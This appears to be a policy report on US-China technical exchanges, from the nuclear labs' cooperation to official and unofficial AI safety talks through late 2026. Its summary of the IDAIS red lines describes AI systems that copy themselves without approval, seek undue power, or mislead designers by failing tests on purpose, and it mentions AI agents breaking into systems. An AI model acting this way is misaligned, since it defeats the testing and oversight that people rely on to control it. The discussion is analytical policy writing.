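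In a few paragraphs on the exchange, the Cox Report alleged that CAEP managers had visited American laboratories to collect intelligence, and that the visits gave them opportunities to target weapons scientists outside the official meetings. Marco Di Capua, a scientist at Livermore, replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999). He takes the committee to be alleging that the exchange was a pipeline for secrets, although the passages he quotes are mostly about risk and opportunity. He answers that the laboratories had recognized the danger from the beginning and had imposed what his abstract calls "elaborate controls". This is a good answer to the suggestion that the exchange was careless, but a weaker one to the charge about private conversations, because rules for a meeting don't govern everything that participants say outside it.

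A better defense is that the man in Taiwan came forward in 1995, before the program's workshops began in 1996, so the workshops cannot have been the source of what he brought. The earlier visits could in theory have been the source, but Hecker notes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

In April 1999, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage from Chinese espionage. It found that China had obtained classified warhead information and that this had probably sped up its program, but thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel recommended a separate assessment of the benefits and risks of the scientific contacts. The Cox Report had also complained that no definite assessment existed. The laboratories could describe their controls in detail, but there was no agreed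 account of whether the benefits of the exchange had outweighed its risks.

American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. The Cox Report strained relations that spring, and so did the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May, after which Beijing suspended its official arms control talks with Washington.

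Officials in both governments later wanted to revive the exchange. In 2003, Linton Brooks, who ran the U.S. nuclear weapons complex, sent a letter proposing to resume it. The Chinese general in charge, Qian Shaojun, wanted the letter to say that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get agreement in Washington to call it legal but not to call it beneficial.

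Hu told Hecker that the general insisted because China's weapons scientists felt humiliated, even in front of their families. The Chinese media had spread the Cox Report's accusations, and much of the public had come to believe that these celebrated scientists owed their success to theft. Neither George W. Bush's administration nor Barack Obama's put the two words in writing, and the exchange between the weapons laboratories never resumed.

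Cooperation continued under other names. The civilian institute held a second demonstration with American laboratories in 2005, and the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The Chinese participants had explicit instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab". CAEP's scientists kept meeting American academics, including members of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences' committee on arms control, which Panofsky had introduced to Chinese weapons scientists in 1988.

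In 2016, China and the United States opened a joint training center for nuclear security near Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, helped host unofficial talks there in July 2026, although it says strategic competition has derailed the official work. Official talks can stop without a spying scandal, as they did in July 2024, when China suspended its arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*.

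Hecker believes that the exchange was right and that the United States lost one of its few ways of learning about China's weapons program when it ended. China continued to work with Russia's weapons institutes. But he also thinks that the Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and did science, and that CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines. A critic could reasonably reply that this knowledge was more valuable to a rival than particular secrets. Hecker answers that the formal program was limited to safeguards and that China built its present capability largely by itself. The second claim is hard to test because nobody can separate what CAEP learned from the visits from what it learned from published research and from scientists returning from American universities.

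### What carries over to AI

The nuclear scientists who made the most progress measured physical quantities, such as ground movement or the amount of plutonium in a container. Compute is a similar kind of quantity, but AI capability is different because a model's score depends on how the testers set up the test, whereas an explosion has the same yield whoever measures it.

Like AI test scores, American and Soviet estimates of nuclear yield depended on assumptions until both countries measured the same explosions. American and Chinese testers could likewise learn to convert one side's scores into the other's by comparing their results on the same open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, although the conversion might fail for a model that responds differently to tools or extra computing time.

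Shared data are available for open-weight models but not for closed ones. The Geneva experts ran into trouble when one country produced new data that the other had not helped collect. Chinese experts would be in much the same position with an American company's test report on its own closed model. A company might also refuse comparisons that look harmless, for the same reason that China's testing institute refused to record mine blasts. If the company revealed how much its private harness improves a model's hacking score, a rival could reinterpret every score the company had already published.

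Repeated trials are harder to apply to AI. Seismologists could spend twenty years improving one system because earthquakes did not change between 1976 and 1996, whereas an AI benchmark may be useless within a year. Experts could replace the tasks but keep the same glossary, file formats and rules for resolving disagreements, which would be worth practicing before a crisis. But one year's results would be a poor guide to the next year's models, so an AI group would have to repeat its comparisons far more often than the Group of Scientific Experts held its three trials.

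A political mandate is the easiest condition to reproduce, at least formally. The Group of Scientific Experts could start work without a treaty, under a decision that defined what it would study and left the political judgment to others. The 2026 dialogue could give AI testers a similar task. But a mandate did not protect the weapons laboratories' exchange, which collapsed once politicians linked it to espionage, even though both governments had approved it, six American agencies supervised it and its topics were narrow.

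General Qian's two conditions suggest a simple precaution. Each year, while relations were good, both governments could have recorded what they had gained from the exchange and what they had withheld. This record would not have stopped the Cox Report, but Brooks could have cited it instead of having to persuade a new administration that the old cooperation had been beneficial. AI testers could keep such a record from their first meeting.

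The nuclear scientists had one advantage that their AI counterparts lack. The states on both sides owned their weapons laboratories, so a government that approved an exchange could also order its laboratories to supply the people and equipment. The closed American AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies.

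## Official U.S.-China talks on AI, 2023 to December 2026

Only the two governments can hold Track 1 talks, though companies may own the models. Most evidence about these talks comes from readouts, the short accounts that each government publishes after a meeting, and from remarks by people who attended. Readouts are good evidence of what a government wants to be seen to have agreed, but poor evidence of how the other side replied. They rarely name anyone below the head of a delegation, so readers can seldom tell whether anyone present had ever tested a model.

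| Date | Place | Who led | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden; Xi | Agreement to hold government talks |
| May 14, 2024 | Geneva | Chhabra and Center; Yang | Exchange of views |
| November 16, 2024 | Lima | Biden; Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 13–15, 2026 | Beijing | Trump; Xi | Agreement to open a new dialogue |
| September 20, 2026 | New York | Bessent; He | First discussion in the new format |
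| September 23–25, 2026 | Washington | Trump; Xi | Terms of the dialogue and the incident channel |
| November 19, 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump; Xi | Understanding on military AI, reported only by the U.S. side |

### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside that their governments should talk about AI. They brought cabinet members and foreign-policy advisers, and neither government presented the meeting as technical. The White House said the future talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. China's account only listed a government dialogue on AI among the summit's results. The presidents left their officials to decide who would attend the talks and what they would discuss.

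The officials needed six months to arrange the first session, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Chhabra had trained as a lawyer and Center as a historian, but both specialized in technology policy. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, was a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Officials from other agencies, including the Chinese ministries in charge of science and industry, joined them.

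Before the session, a senior U.S. official told reporters that Washington was not seeking technical cooperation with China and would not negotiate over its limits on technology exports. Afterwards, the White House said the U.S. delegation had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

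### Why Geneva produced little

Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment and the Brookings Institution, two Washington think tanks, say that the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva session and China sent foreign-policy officials, but Asia Society's analysis found technical expertise lacking on both sides.

The choice of leaders partly supports Carnegie and Brookings, since the Americans were responsible for technology policy and Yang was not. But officials who make technology policy may never have tested a model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was only months old in May 2024 and China had no equivalent, so neither government had many evaluators to send.

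The two accounts may not conflict. Carnegie and Brookings compare the delegations with each other, while Asia Society compares both with the expertise the subject required. The American team could have been more technical than the Chinese one and still been unable to judge a claim about a model's hacking ability.

China may also have had a reason to keep its engineers at home. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a talk by Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the U.S. embassy in Beijing. Chu argued that dialogue helps Washington understand where China is going with AI and what its vulnerabilities are, which Washington might then exploit. She spoke in 2026 to persuade Americans that talks serve their interests. A Chinese official who expected the Americans to think this way in 2024 might well have preferred to send diplomats because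 they would not know the technical details that engineers could reveal.

In its account of Geneva, Beijing instead stresses export controls. If the Chinese delegation came mainly to complain about restrictions that Washington had already refused to discuss, more engineers would have made little difference. But the controls did not prevent every agreement, since they were still in force six months later when the two presidents agreed on nuclear weapons in Lima.

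The timing also weakens Asia Society's view that poor staffing was the main reason the Geneva channel did not outlast the change of U.S. administration. Biden remained in office for eight months after the session. When his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese side announced that a second round would take place at a suitable time, but it never took place. The channel was already idle when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

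Full attendance lists, with each person's job, would show which description of the delegations is more accurate, but the public readouts do not include them. Former officials also have an interest in blaming the other side. Even with such lists, we could not tell whether better-qualified delegations would have achieved more. The American decision to rule out technical cooperation seems at least as important as the staffing, because it left any experts who attended with little technical work to do.

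### The Lima statement

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, so its existence is not in dispute.

The promise covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not AI that analyzes radar data for signs of an attack or guides conventional weapons. A president could keep the final decision and still base it on a false alarm from an AI system. The statement also provides no way to check whether either country is complying.

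Some Chinese scholars want to build on the Lima commitment. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 article, summarizes proposals by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University. Sun would extend the commitment to other nuclear powers, such as Russia, Britain and France, and add more detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines. Diplomats would need people who understand warning and command software to write Sun's rules, though they could write the Lima sentence by themselves.

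The same article credits the Geneva session with producing the Lima statement. Geneva may have helped, but the fact that it came first is weak evidence that it did, because a U.S. official had publicly asked China for this commitment before the session and unofficial groups had discussed the idea for years.

### From the gap to the Beijing summit

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, and the Chinese account mentioned AI as a possible area of cooperation, but no dialogue followed. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to Track 1 talks at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In April, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos made officials in both countries more worried about AI-driven cyberattacks.

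Trump visited Beijing the following month. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up a government dialogue, but gave no details of its scope. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, including terrorists and criminal gangs.

That aim would probably require more of China than of the United States, because Chinese developers publish more of their strongest models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned around the time of the summit that security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI and open-source models. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had described a broader purpose, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries "check brakes before setting off".

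Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was present at the Beijing summit and again in Washington in September. He is an engineer who understands AI hardware, but his company wanted to sell chips to China, so he would have been an awkward choice for a neutral adviser. His presence does not show that he took part in the discussions on AI safety.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm that timeline. Chow notes that the two governments had announced few details by July 11, eight weeks after the summit. Their first known discussion took place on September 20, more than 18 weeks after the summit.

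### The New York talks

He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in New York. Bessent led the American one, joined by the U.S. trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Bessent is a former hedge fund manager, Greer is a trade lawyer, and He Lifeng has spent his career in economic administration. They met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters a few days before Xi was due at the White House.

Bessent told reporters that the talks had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave AI much less attention. Its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes a meeting on trade and adds at the end that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Neither account mentions a technical official. Advisers may have attended without appearing in the news,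 but there is no public evidence that anyone in New York could have questioned a claim about AI capabilities.

China's commerce ministry nevertheless counts this meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. In 2024, the foreign ministry called the Geneva session the first meeting of a government dialogue on AI. Beijing had therefore started over in a different format, with economic officials in charge.

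The new format has an advantage over Geneva because Bessent and He meet often and report to people who can act on what they agree. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. A middle-ranking diplomat like Yang could not have promised much. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks, and Bessent is involved in both the talks and the trade restrictions. His department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

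### The September agreement

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on September 25, and the Chinese foreign ministry issued an eight-point list of results the next day. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, summarizes the American text, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* summarizes the Chinese one. They agree on most of the practical terms:

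| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | Beijing respects Washington's wording |
| Topic of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Technical staff | None reported | None reported |
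| What counts as an incident | No definition reported | No definition reported |

The clearest difference is over what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports the White House claim that the two leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry courteously avoided adopting the term, saying only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American wording.

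The name could cause practical problems. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, so an "SI incident", read literally, would exclude a break-in by an ordinary AI agent, the kind of incident that has already happened. The White House presumably did not intend that exclusion, since Trump uses the term for AI in general. But a duty officer deciding whether to call Beijing would need a clearer definition.

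Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and copies nothing. The two sides would have to know whether that is serious enough to report, and whether Washington should call when it first suspects the break-in or only after the developer confirms it. A low threshold would produce many calls about minor faults, while a high one might delay the warning until after China had blamed the U.S. government.

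The September terms also leave open whether either government must use the channel to warn the other, since a channel alone creates no such duty. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says the channel is for major AI emergencies, and Bessent has since spoken of "serious incidents". Both phrases suggest a fairly high threshold but give no way to measure it. The channel was still not working by mid-November, so neither government had tested its own interpretation.

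The governments also described the dialogue's wider purpose differently. According to China's readout, as reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two sides can continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on September 28 that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Bessent suggested that the talks might produce protocols for dealing with uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports both Guo's and Bessent's remarks.

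Bessent's list is closer to what technical specialists could work on. Covering it would still require several kinds of specialists, because an expert on runaway agents may know nothing about viruses. Neither side has publicly assigned an agency to any of these subjects.

### Bessent's speech of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

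This was the first item on the official agenda that would clearly require model testers. But Bessent said only that he expected the exchange, not that China had agreed to it. The exchange appears in neither the reported September terms nor the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting.

Beijing might still accept the idea. At the time of the Beijing summit, two Chinese scholars, Cai and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, had recommended exchanges on model evaluation. Xiao thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap. Cai cautioned that China would not accept being drawn into testing or compliance rules that the United States had written alone. Neither speaks for the government, but their views suggest that the exchange would have to be reciprocal.

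Bessent's description of the dialogue's purpose also changed. In May, he emphasized keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. By September, he had added uncontrollable agents to his concerns, and in November he spoke of misunderstandings and testing. These aims are compatible but call for different experts. A specialist in protecting model weights could help keep models away from non-state actors, while testing requires someone who runs evaluations. Neither government can be sure whom to send until the two agree on an agenda.

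### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, was also on the trip. Press accounts of the meeting do not mention anyone from CAISI.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the interview: that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

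An automated air-defense system that shot down a drone without human approval would break the first version of the rule but probably not the second, since one interception is hardly a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who switched the system on a week earlier.

China's account contains neither version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention weapons, the AI dialogue or the incident channel. The two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically.

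Xi's remark is consistent with what Bessent reported but does not confirm it. Chinese officials had used almost the same phrase about human control in September, when nobody claimed an agreement on military AI. The U.S. government had not yet released its own account of the summit when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports a third description, from Trump, who said on November 20 that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details or date. His words suggest that the two countries still have to negotiate the guardrails, whereas Bessent spoke of an agreement already made. The announcement was still a change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

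The presidents probably discussed human control of military AI, because the American and Chinese accounts are all consistent with this. There is no good public evidence that Xi accepted either of Bessent's formulas. The Lima statement is much narrower, but it is a firmer commitment because both governments put it in writing.

### The November round and Miami

It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due in November took place. The report in 聯合新聞網 dated the next round to the 27th, which from context means November 27. It said both sides had recently confirmed the date and their teams had discussed the agenda and participants in several online and in-person contacts.

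The report appeared before the meeting was due, so it is evidence only of a plan. It does not name the participants, so it does not show whether either side intended to bring testers. It also gives the deadline agreed in September as the fourth quarter, while the American and Chinese texts both specify November. If the report is right about the deadline, a December meeting would not be late.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Press reports on the meeting focus on trade and chip controls and give no agenda for AI. The two governments must also decide what to do about their trade truce, which expires on January 10. Bessent and He, who lead the AI dialogue, are the natural people to negotiate that, so they will have another urgent subject to deal with.

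## Unofficial talks among researchers, former officials and companies

American and Chinese scientists, retired officials and company staff kept meeting during the two years without official talks on AI. Outsiders know about these meetings mostly from joint statements and participants' accounts. A joint statement is good evidence of what its signers would say in public, but it leaves out whatever they could not agree on. Participants usually think the talks are worth their time, so their accounts tend to be favorable. The most detailed public accounts come from Americans.

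### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. An organization called the Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organizers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. All five meetings so far have produced a joint statement:

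| Meeting | Testing | Red lines | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Independent audits of frontier developers | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one | Governments monitor large data centers |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Developers must show that a system is safe | Five specific lines | International audit of national rules |
| Venice, September 2024 | A "safety case" for the most capable models | Early-warning levels below the Beijing lines | Research on ways for states to check claims |
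| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety evaluations and red-teaming | Global lines that others can verify | An international body to coordinate it |
| London, April 2026 | National testing capacity; tests before release | None, but thresholds for delaying a release | No checks between states |

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the most specific about red lines. Under its first four, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. The fifth forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four. Tests for the other four depend on this one, because evaluators can't conclude that a model lacks a dangerous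 ability if it may be failing the test on purpose.

These lines are easier to write than to test. The line on cyberattacks refers to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" but does not define a serious loss, so two people who signed the statement could disagree about whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had crossed it. It also leaves evaluators to choose the practice network, the token limit and the number of runs for a test.

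The Beijing signers wanted developers to prove safety through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Six months later, the Venice signers acknowledged that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) therefore asks developers of the most capable models for a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. It also calls for methods that states could use to check the safety claims of developers and perhaps of other states. Of the five statements, this one comes closest to addressing the problem that an expert channel would have to solve.

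The London statement, published in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news release from the university's Institute for AI Industry Research, is more modest. It says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, but asks each leading country to build its own capacity to test models for hacking and biological skills. Either government could start building this capacity without the other's permission, but the U.S. government would still have to trust a Chinese evaluator's report on a closed Chinese model.

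The statement's signers also ask leading countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks, which would help more with incidents than with capability claims. They want testing for the most dangerous hacking skills before release to be legally required rather than voluntary, and consider this especially important for open-weight models.

Most of the signers are academics. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which published the Ditchley Park statement, lists 19 people, none of whom reported a job at a company that trains frontier models. The lists for the next three meetings, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, include five people who worked for developers of large models: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance, Zhu Yibo of StepFun, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed twice. Nobody on the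 first four lists reported a job at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

A chief executive such as Zhang Peng can put what he signs into practice, but a researcher such as Bowman has to argue for it inside his company. Neither man's signature gives a foreign government the right to test a model.

Some of the Chinese signers are close to their government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three of the statements. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not on the list of signers, although two of his laboratory's researchers are.

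After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and executives. The organizers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* says that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". The presentations show that the scientists had access to senior officials, but the enthusiasm may have been politeness and did not commit the officials to anything.

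### Talks on AI and national security

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security since October 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), experts on national security and technology met regularly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The meetings continued through the pandemic and a change of U.S. administration. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, said there had been 11 rounds by January 2025 (Xu, China Daily, 2025).

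The dialogue's main products are parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreements to emphasize human control over nuclear decisions, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Parallel glossaries suit rivals because each side can keep its own definitions and learn where the other's differ. Tsinghua CISS has also published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report on policy in both countries.

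The dialogue's organizers say in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has kept it going, because both governments see that AI could cause an escalation neither wants. That seems a fair explanation of why the dialogue survived several bad years. It may also explain why the talks have mostly covered military risk, where each side could be harmed by the other's mistakes.

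The best public account of how such talks work is DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, which covers a series on military AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the series around 2020. The article quotes him and a former senior U.S. official at length about a May 2024 meeting, but does not name the organizers.

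The former official says the Chinese side first wanted to discuss broad principles. The participants then acted out a scenario in which a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Green-Land" to hit a plane from "Blue-Land" and kill the pilot. They soon recognized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless Green-Land had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The official thinks this persuaded the Chinese participants to discuss details.

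The two sides began by defining their terms. They meant different things by "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the Americans' word "system" could be translated back to them as "platform". According to Shanahan, they understood the differences only after both had written down their definitions. They also worked on a voluntary code of conduct.

The group next worked on guidelines for testing military AI, which the American participants hoped to finalize in Thailand. One part covered accident investigations. The former official doubted that either country would ever let the other's investigators examine one of its weapons, so the group looked for standards that would let each country trust the other to find the cause of an accident and fix the weapon before using it again. The incident channel will need similar standards for AI agents, because a warning is of limited use if the same agent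 is put back into operation without being fixed.

Discussing details also exposed disagreements that had not surfaced in talks about principles. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level", which the Americans took to mean accepting a 25% chance of an accident. He may have been joking, but the former official remembers the exchange as contentious.

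### Companies in the room

In July and October 2023, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, which relays the Financial Times report, the companies sent scientists and policy experts, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state institutions. They discussed the risks of AI and encouraged investment in safety research. The two governments knew about the talks.

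The Shaikh Group, a mediation organization that specializes in conflict regions such as the Middle East, led the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, according to DailyAI. Staff from American AI companies were therefore talking mainly to Chinese academics and state researchers. Nobody present could have described how ByteDance tested its models in as much detail as the American staff could describe their own companies' testing.

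Companies from both countries have cooperated more directly on written standards. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* describes how Ant Group, Tencent, Baidu, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked through the Geneva-based World Digital Technology Academy to develop security standards for large language models. Such standards can give engineers a common list of things to check. Companies can draft them without showing competitors their models, which probably makes the work easier for legal departments to accept.

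The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, covers AI in its dialogue on the digital economy. The October 2025 round led to the committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The two delegations discussed chips, AI, 5G and 6G networks, and ways for the governments to communicate more about these subjects, and then made joint recommendations to both governments. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs a similar dialogue on economics that includes AI.

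Less is public about the talks that Samm Sacks attended in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's report, she calls them "very substantive" and says she heard "a sense of shared vulnerability", despite disputes over chips and stolen technology. No joint statement from the talks has appeared, which doesn't show that they failed but leaves outsiders relying on her description.

### Did the talks change policy?

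Shanahan makes the boldest claim for the Track 2 talks, telling KPBS that the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue." He was poorly placed to know whether the two presidents would have reached it without those talks. He had left the government by 2020, so he saw the unofficial talks from the inside but not the preparations for the Lima meeting.

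The order of events is consistent with his claim, because Brookings and Tsinghua had by then been discussing AI and security for five years. But Washington had publicly asked for the commitment before the Geneva session, so it needed no persuading after that. If unofficial talks were decisive in the final months, they were decisive by persuading Beijing, and outsiders know least about how the government there decided.

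Better evidence could include a Chinese official's account of what changed the government's mind, or a dated briefing note showing that a participant brought the idea to decision-makers before they had settled on it. A distinctive phrase that appeared first in an unofficial draft and later in the official text would also help, but the Lima promise is so short and simple that its wording gives few such clues.

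Any assessment of the unofficial talks should also count their failures. The military series spent years on autonomous weapons, a code of conduct and testing guidelines, but the two governments have announced no agreement based on that work. Unofficial talks continued throughout the two-year gap in official ones. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls that gap remarkable, and as deputy director of CISS she was well placed to argue against it. Long dialogue evidently isn't enough by itself. The nuclear promise may have succeeded where the rest did not because neither government had to give up much.

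An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting was more cautious, telling DefenseScoop that AI "probably" would not have been among the results of the 2023 Woodside summit without Track 2 talks, because officials had to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. The participant said that former American officials tell their old colleagues about the talks "over a beer" and hope the Chinese do the same.

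That explanation is believable, and the American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. But half of the explanation is only a hope, and the presidents had other reasons to discuss AI. By the time of the Woodside summit, ChatGPT had been public for a year and Britain had just hosted an international summit on AI safety.

Sarah Beran's account of how the military talks resumed is stronger evidence, because she was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council and saw both the unofficial meetings and the negotiations. It shows that the U.S. government used Track 2 talks to prepare for official ones, but not that the Track 2 talks caused military contacts to resume, since both presidents may have wanted that anyway. The ideas also seem to have started with officials, so government policy shaped the unofficial talks at least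 as much as the reverse.

The same thing may be happening with AI. Beran, now the National Committee's incoming president, said in September that the committee was considering how to use whatever Trump and Xi said together as a starting point for its next meeting.

Similar ideas can also have a common cause. The London scientists warned that hacking skills would spread to non-state actors a month before Bessent made stopping that spread his aim for the official dialogue. He might have heard about their statement, but anyone who had read about Mythos could have reached the same conclusion on their own.

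The evidence suggests that unofficial talks can let governments try out proposals at low risk and can teach participants what the other side means by the terms it uses. It does not show that the talks produced any particular agreement. They may matter most on new subjects, as Brookings argues, because its dialogue could explore questions before the governments had fully developed their positions. Methods for testing frontier models are still a new subject, which is a reason to discuss them in Track 2 talks even if nobody can promise results.

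### What unofficial experts lack

Participants in unofficial talks can't commit their governments. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told KPBS that such talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground but can't make up for a lack of leadership. He said they need some support from both governments to work. Some participants say the Trump administration pays less attention to them than its predecessors did. An American who returns from Beijing with a good proposal may therefore have nobody in the administration to give it to.

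They also lack evidence of their own about the most capable systems. The London statement says that frontier AI can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. This probably refers to Mythos. Anthropic gave no Chinese organization access to it, so the Chinese scientists who signed the statement were presumably relying on what the company and Western testers had published. Former officials may know more from classified work, but they can't share it with the other side.

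Company engineers could fill part of the gap if more of them attended the talks. Because so few staff from leading developers take part, the statements can cover what companies ought to prove but contain little about what would be practical. None of these series has published a joint test of a model. Xiao has proposed exchanges on model evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks. Both would require people who run evaluations rather than policy writers.

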